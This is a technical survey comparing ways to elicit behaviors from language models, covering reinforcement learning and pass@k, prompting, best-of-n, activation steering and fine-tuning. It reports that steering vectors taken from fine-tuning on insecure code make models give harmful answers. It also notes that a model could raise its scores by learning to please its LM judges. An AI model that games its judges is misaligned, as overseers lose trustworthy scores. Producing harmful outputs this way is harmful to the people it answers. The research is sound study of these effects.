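In tests on code, a limit of 2,000 tokens hid the crossing between the pass@k curves. It cut off the trained models more often than the base model and put them behind at every k, although they had higher pass@1 than the base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

Chance can also produce a crossing. Pass@k at neighboring values of k comes from the same responses, so separate error bars at each k do not test whether the curves cross. Yang instead used confidence bands that cover the whole curve. Nine public models were tested at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the bands supported a crossing for only one, narrowly. After a correction for testing nine models, they supported none. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

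Some fine-tuned models still fell behind their base models at large k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 8 and 11 points higher than their base models at k = 1, but about 2 points lower at k = 128. The results did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. Each of the smaller models failed on 33 problems that its base model had solved within 128 attempts, and solved 11 or 12 that its base model had not.

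The base model's success rate on a problem did not determine whether a trained model lost the ability to solve it. The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, one of the smaller models, ProRL-1.5B, solved one of them in 105 of its attempts and the other in none. On the problems they lost, the trained models tended to settle on a single wrong answer. Steering a trained model by supplying the opening of a correct solution usually failed on the problems most resistant to it. When Yang gave ProRL-1.5B the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it succeeded only 17% of the time.

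Yang also trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, both ways. Four versions learned by GRPO from their own attempts, and a fifth learned from written solutions to 1,405 problems. Yang tested all five on 3,000 new problems, sampling up to 4,096 times on the hard ones. GRPO gave the larger gain at k = 1, 23 points in one run compared with 12 for supervised training. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around k = 200, and at k = 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. The supervised version solved 24 more than the base model at k = 4,096, and its lead over the base model was statistically supported at every k.

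The GRPO deficits at k = 4,096 are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the crossing was statistically clear in only one of the four runs. The contrast still makes sense, because written solutions can contain methods that the base model seldom tries. The GRPO versions also produced only about four different answers per problem, compared with nine for the supervised version and 18 for the base model.

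### A trained model that led at every k

Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning (RL) to their supervised 27B model, which raised pass@1 for specifications from 18.7% to 65.7% on 300 test problems. The RL model scored higher than the supervised model at every k, reaching 96.3% at k = 256 compared with 85.7%. Within 256 attempts, it solved 33 problems that the supervised model did not, and missed only one that the supervised model solved.

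The gap between the starting model and the trained model shrank from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, mainly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. Even 256 failed attempts don't prove that a problem is outside the starting model's support, since a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The result does show that the starting model needed more than 32 times as many attempts to match the trained model's pass@8.

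The reward and the test used the same kinds of checks, including language models as judges, so the model could have raised its scores by learning to please the judges. Two experts confirmed 90 of the 100 accepted specifications they reviewed, so the scores are somewhat too high. But pass@1 also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate benchmark that compares each specification with an expert's.

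The reward gave partial credit: 0.1 for a specification that failed to compile, 0.2 for one that compiled but failed its tests, 0.4 for one that passed the tests but fell short on overall quality, and 1 for one that passed everything. In 37% of the groups of specifications, none passed everything, so the model would have learned nothing from those groups under a yes-or-no reward. With partial credit, scores differed within 88% of those groups, so the model could learn from them. The program also drew 40% of each batch from the model's failed attempts, with compiler errors or judges' comments attached, and trained the model to repair them.

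### What separates the cases

The table compares each trained model with the model it started from, in percentage points.

| Source | Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at the largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-14B | +2.1 | −3.4 (k = 64) |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | Qwen3-4B | +9.5 | −0.2 (k = 256) |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | Qwen3-8B | +8.6 | −1.5 (k = 256) |
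| Zhou | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary GRPO | +14.9 | −0.8 (k = 256) |
| Zhou | Qwen2.5-7B, rare solutions protected | +18.8 | +3.9 (k = 256) |
| Yang | DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 (k = 128) |
| Yang | AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 (k = 128) |
| Yang | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised | +12 | +0.8 (k = 4,096) |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, specifications | +47.0 | +10.6 (k = 256) |

Most of the losses at large k are small. On math, the trained model's lead usually disappears, which is weaker than the claim that training destroys ability.

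The reward is a better candidate for explaining the AuXSpec result than a weak starting point. Qwen3-4B-Base began with a lower pass@1 on AIME than the supervised 27B model had on specifications, and its trained version still lost its lead by k = 256. Ordinary RLVR on math gives credit only for a correct final answer, so the model learns nothing directly from problems on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and argues that such problems need some outside structure before rewards can help. Wang and colleagues supplied structure through partial credit and error messages. Clay and colleagues varied the reward directly and found that, with their toy target, the choice of reward determined whether the model could learn a nearly absent behavior at all.

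The tasks also differ. Every Lean specification has to compile, so learning to write valid Lean helps on every problem. Compilation failures fell from 49% of the 27B model's training attempts in the first 40 steps to 15.5% in the last 40. In Liu's terms, training made the strategies themselves work better, which the theorem doesn't account for. Math problems may more often call for different approaches that compete for probability. No experiment has distinguished this explanation from the one about rewards.

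None of the problems that decide these comparisons is as rare as a one-in-a-billion behavior. The 27B model made about 251,000 attempts at writing or repairing specifications during reinforcement learning. A behavior with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt would have had about a 0.03% chance of appearing at all. To teach the model such a behavior, the developer would need to give partial credit for steps toward it that are each common enough to appear in training, or use text that already shows it.

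## The methods compared on the same targets

A few studies test several methods on the same task, which removes the differences in models, tests and scoring that make separate results hard to compare. Most of their targets are behaviors that a model already shows fairly often or will produce when asked, so these studies provide more evidence about the resources the methods need and their side effects than about rare behavior.

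### Rewriting text toward a goal

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) tested prompting, best-of-n and reinforcement learning on rewriting text. It uses fixed formulas to score every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request such as "make this much harder to read and slightly longer" corresponds to a target point in these four dimensions, and the steering error is the straight-line distance from that point to the model's rewrite.

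They also measure two parts of the error separately. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the error at right angles to the request, divided by the distance the text moved. Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but both rise by 0.3. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32, miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

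The main test had 2,048 requests, made by pairing each of 64 source texts with 32 goals, and every request involved changing three of the four properties. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking points at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, the best of any model with a single response. Models tended to make a text more formal when they made it harder to read. Llama 3.3 70B's error was 0.535 on requests that went against this tendency (harder but less formal text, or easier but more formal text), compared with 0.404 when the two changes went together.

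Chang and colleagues tried rewording the prompt by adding specific editing instructions, asking the model to explain its edits, and telling it to change nothing else. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best wording cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe under every wording.

Best-of-n did better. It picked the draft with the lowest steering error, calculated with the same formulas as the test, so reward model mistakes couldn't affect the choice. With four drafts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model's error with one response, including GPT-4.1's 0.429. But doubling the number of drafts never lowered the error by more than 0.031, so 128 drafts can't have brought it much below 0.25. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model can produce good rewrites but rarely does. Some good rewrites may have been impossible in this test, because the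 sampler discarded every token with less than a fifth of the top token's probability.

The reinforcement learning experiment used a simpler version of the task, with only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was for a change in just one of them. The reward was based on the same steering error. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over 1,024 requests on texts it had not trained on.

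| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, one response | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Unmodified, best-of-128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

On average, a single response from the trained model was closer to the goal than the best of 128 responses from the original model. On at least some requests, the trained model must therefore often produce a kind of rewrite that the original model seldom produced in 128 tries.

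The side-effect score rose slightly after training, but the original model's score was misleadingly low. Unlike the trained model, which never did this, the original model copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which caused no side effects but also did nothing the user asked for.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both properties, which it had not seen in training. Before training, side effects were worse when the two changes went against the model's habit (0.330) than when they went along with it (0.216). Training nearly closed this gap, mainly because side effects got worse on the easier requests (0.322), while they hardly improved on the harder ones (0.317). Chang and colleagues nevertheless read the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the properties independently.

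### AxBench in 2025 and 2026

Wu, Arora and colleagues released AxBench in 2025 to compare prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. Each answer is rated on how well it expresses a given concept, on its relevance and on its fluency. Its score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

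The first six rows of the table are the original results, which Heyman and Vandeputte reprint alongside later ones. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labels, to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A developer can then steer the model by strengthening one feature. HyperSteer trains a second network that turns a description of the concept into a steering vector. FLAS, from *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), trains a network that moves the activations along a path that depends on the concept.

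| Method | Year | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2025 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 2025 | 0.714 | not reported |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 2025 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| One trained vector | 2025 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 2025 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 2025 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| HyperSteer | 2025 | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 2026 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
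| FLAS | 2026 | 1.025 | 1.185 |

In the original ranking, prompting came first, and fine-tuning was close behind on the smaller model. Vectors computed without training did very badly. By 2026 several trained steering methods had passed prompting, although the lead on the 9B model was small. FLAS also works on concepts left out of its training, scoring 1.113 on the 9B model compared with 1.091 for prompting.

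Much of the improvement came from better ways of finding a vector. On Gemma 2 9B, a single fixed vector at one layer scored 0.322 when Wu, Arora and colleagues computed it by difference-in-means, and 0.903 when Heyman and Vandeputte trained it to reproduce the activation changes that a prompt causes. On the 2B model, the same training gave only 0.311. A stronger language model wrote AxBench's training text, with 72 examples per concept, so the trained methods had help that a plain prompt does not get.

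Sparse autoencoders also did better when retested. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the original test used poor labels for the features. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but still scored below prompting. They also think prompting is a somewhat unfair standard, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection has some force when judging an interpretability tool, but for someone who wants the behavior, it just means that instruction training has already made the behaviors in AxBench easy to get.

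The newer methods' lead over prompting also depends on what the benchmark measures. In Yang and colleagues' broader test of side effects, the activation methods that outperformed prompting also had worse side effects, and fine-tuning had a similar problem. On the 2B model, LoRA raised concept expression by 1.08 points, slightly more than prompting did, but lowered relevance by 0.30 points, nearly three times as much as prompting. FLAS raised concept expression by 1.06 points and lowered relevance by 0.67. When the instructions were in other languages, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall AxBench score, LoRA kept 92% and FLAS kept 43%.

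Prompting also did well in *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks where a model must decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. On all three models tested, prompting beat every steering method at following instructions and at succeeding in the next step of a task. On Qwen3-8B, one steering vector led to slightly more correct first decisions than prompting (42.0% compared with 40.5%), but it succeeded in the next step only 16.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

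Steering beats prompting on some broader traits. The filtered vectors of Xenos and colleagues lost to a short prompt on AxBench but beat it on emotions, personality traits and truthful answers with all three models. On Gemma 2 9B, the emotion scores were 89.4 for steering and 76.7 for prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* notes that AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very specific. A fixed vector has trouble with specific requirements, so the choice of targets probably explains part of the disagreement.

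Developers can also combine prompting and steering. Heyman and Vandeputte gave models a formatting instruction in the prompt and also steered them toward following it. Compared with the prompt alone, adding steering raised the rate at which models followed the instruction from 61.8% to 85.5% for Mistral 7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% for Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell by 6 points on Mistral and hardly changed on Gemma.

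### How much of a training effect one vector carries

If fine-tuning mostly pushes every input in the same direction, a developer could replace the new weights with a few stored vectors. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a side effect of fine-tuning, in which models trained to write code with security flaws sometimes become less safe on subjects unrelated to code.

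Cao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on such code. They ran the same 6,000 prompts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. Then they added three times that average to the original model's activations at selected layers, while it read the prompt and, in the main setup, while it wrote the first three tokens. The table shows how often answers to 313 harmful requests were both harmful and coherent.

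| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering had a larger effect in every model than the training used to derive the steering vectors, and a second set of requests gave the same ordering. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result depends on what the models learned in training.

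Steering shifted the activations much more than training did, so these figures don't mean that a vector carries more than the whole training effect. On Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues steered four neighboring layers. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so by the last of those layers the total shift was roughly 12 times the average difference at one layer. They also varied the strength in a separate test, whose rates don't quite match the main table. With the difference at its original size, only 0.3% of answers were harmful and coherent. At 2.5 times that size the share was 37%, and at five times it was zero because almost none of the output was coherent.

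The vectors also left out part of what the models had learned. Harmful answers from the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B often included code that nobody had asked for, with an average score of 40 out of 100 for such content. Under steering, the average was 11, although the broad change in behavior remained.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured the constant part of a training effect without enlarging it. LoRA adds ΔW z to the output of a weight matrix, where z is the matrix's input and ΔW is the trained change. They split this into

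ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW (z − μ)

where μ is the average of z over many inputs. The first term is the same for every input, and the second varies. Across 18 models and 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, keeping only the constant term preserved 85% of LoRA's improvement. Removing it preserved 61%, and two other ways of removing it preserved 84% and 75%. The constant part was therefore enough for most of the gain, but the models could get much of the same gain without it.

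Gröger and colleagues then trained one constant vector per layer directly. Average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unmodified models. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8%, so its settings may not have been the best. Adila and colleagues found that one trained vector per layer fell 2.6 to 4.7 points short of full fine-tuning, but their tests included math and long texts. Most of Gröger and colleagues' tests require only a short answer or a choice from a list, so a fixed vector has less opportunity to push the wrong way later in a response.

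Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already holds the expertise and that training only has to move it into the right state. But in their own experiments, vectors trained on arbitrary rules, such as a made-up table that pairs words with answers, did as well as LoRA. The base model could not have contained those tables, so the vectors must have stored them, while the base model supplied the ability to use a table.

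The clearest limit of constant vectors was that they could not add an ability the model lacked, whereas LoRA could by changing the weights. This limit appeared in tests on early published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. After 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors worked for 38 to 41.

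Results also depend on how a developer finds the vector. On nine behaviors, including personas, output formats and the arbitrary tables, the trained vectors produced the target behavior at an average rate of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best vectors computed from contrasting examples reached 0.17. If a difference-in-means vector fails to produce a behavior, that is therefore poor evidence that steering cannot produce it.

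### What a model can produce and what people can get from it

All of these comparisons assume that someone can specify the target. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, look at what happens when a person has a particular result in mind and must steer by writing prompts. They divide the person's disappointment into two gaps:

best possible result − result obtained = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result obtained)

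The producibility gap is the difference in value to the user between a perfect image and the best one the model can make, and the steerability gap is the difference between that best image and the one the user ends up with. If a perfect image would be worth 10 points to a user, the best one the model can make is worth 9, and the user ends up with one worth 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A model that always produced the same image would have no steerability gap, since the user would always get the best it could make, but it would be useless to most people.

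To measure the second gap alone, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate goal images and asked people to reproduce them with the same model. The model had already made each image, so the producibility gap was zero. The study covered ten image generators, 554 goal images and 277 participants, who had five attempts at each image. Separate raters found 60% of the results unsatisfactory. They were very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%.

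Practice helped only a little. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal image than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Automatically rewriting the first prompt, without any knowledge of the goal, achieved more than half of the participants' improvement, so much of it came from having more tries. Raters judged that 54% of first prompts described the goal image better than they described the image the model made from them, so poor descriptions were not the whole problem.

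Vafa and colleagues then let people steer by choosing among images suggested by a program trained with reinforcement learning. The improvement was more than twice what people got from rewriting prompts. In a smaller study with language models, people also had difficulty reproducing a given output.

With a language model, the first gap needs a more careful definition. If "can produce" covers any output with nonzero probability, the gap is always zero and every failure counts as a failure of steering. Using the model's own outputs as goals avoids this, because the model produced each one from an ordinary prompt. The 60% figure therefore reflects how hard it is for people to reach fairly accessible outputs. Outputs that the model almost never produces from any prompt people would think of should be even harder to reach.

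### Behaviors at three levels of rarity

No published study seems to have tested best-of-n, guided decoding, draft revision and activation steering on one task at the same KL divergence. Existing comparisons cover two or three methods at a time. Yuan and colleagues compared SEA with best-of-n, and Hu and colleagues compared guidance at uncertain tokens with best-of-n. Raj matched steering settings by lost accuracy instead of divergence. Yang and colleagues included prompting and fine-tuning but neither best-of-n nor guided decoding.

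Matching the methods would take some care. A tester can estimate the divergence of a guided, steered or fine-tuned model by sampling from it and averaging the log-ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. Best-of-n usually has only an upper bound. For soft best-of-n with setting β, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives the bound

KL ≤ ln [ n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−R/β)) ]

where R is the largest possible reward. However large n becomes, this never exceeds R/β, so a tester could keep the divergence under a chosen limit. Draft revision is the hardest to match, because the probability of its final text is a sum over every draft and edit that could have led there.

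Without such a study, the table shows calculations of what each method would need to give a behavior a 50% chance of appearing. A response has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ if, for example, it needs 40 steps that each succeed one time in ten.

| | Base probability 10⁻³ | Base probability 10⁻⁹ | Base probability 10⁻⁴⁰ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum KL divergence | 2.8 nats | 9.7 nats | 45.4 nats | Calculated |
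| Best-of-n: drafts | 693 | 693 million | 7 × 10³⁹ | Calculated |
| Guided decoding: average factor per token | 1.06 | 1.22 | 2.5 | Calculated |
| Guided decoding: outside help | None beyond a reward | A guide trained on outside examples | A guide that knows most of the response | Judgment |
| Stepwise checking: tries | 30 | 90 | 400 | Calculated |
| Stepwise checking: outside help | A verifier trained on base samples | An exact verifier, or one trained on outside solutions | An exact verifier | Judgment |
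| Draft revision: outside help | A reward model | A reward for partial progress | A reward for partial progress at nearly every step | Judgment |
| Fixed vector: accuracy left on an unrelated question | 58% | 4% | Almost none | Calculated |
| Activation steering: outside help | A vector from contrasting examples | Vectors trained on outside examples | A trained network that varies the push | Judgment |
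| Supervised fine-tuning: updates | 80 | 220 | 930 | Calculated |
| Supervised fine-tuning: outside help | None, since base samples include successes | Training text | Training text | Judgment |
| Reinforcement learning: chance of a success in a million samples | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | One in 10³⁴ | Calculated |
| Reinforcement learning: outside help | A yes-or-no reward | Partial credit, or training text first | Partial credit, or training text first | Judgment |

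The calculated entries assume that the reward model and the verifier make no mistakes, that the guided response is 100 tokens long, and that each correct step in stepwise checking has a probability of 0.1, with the search continuing until it succeeds. The fixed-vector row uses the one-token example based on Wolf and colleagues' model, with the same strengths as before. The row on supervised updates uses the earlier illustration, in which each update raises one token's logit by at most 0.1. Real models will differ, but how the numbers grow is more reliable than the numbers themselves.

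When a behavior's probability falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, the main change is where a developer can get information about it. A million responses will include about 1,000 examples of the more common behavior, enough to train a guide, a verifier or the model itself, but almost certainly none of the rarer one. At 10⁻⁴⁰, sampling is no longer feasible. Best-of-n would need about 200 trillion years, even if a billion computers each drew a billion drafts a second. A developer who already has good training text, though, would need only about four times as many updates as at 10⁻⁹.

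An output's rarity alone doesn't determine which of these resources a developer will need to produce it. A model that gets a question in English might answer in Thai less than once in 10⁴⁰ tries, but adding "answer in Thai" to the prompt can make a Thai answer nearly certain. A correct proof of a hard theorem might be equally rare, but asking for a correct proof doesn't help the model find one.
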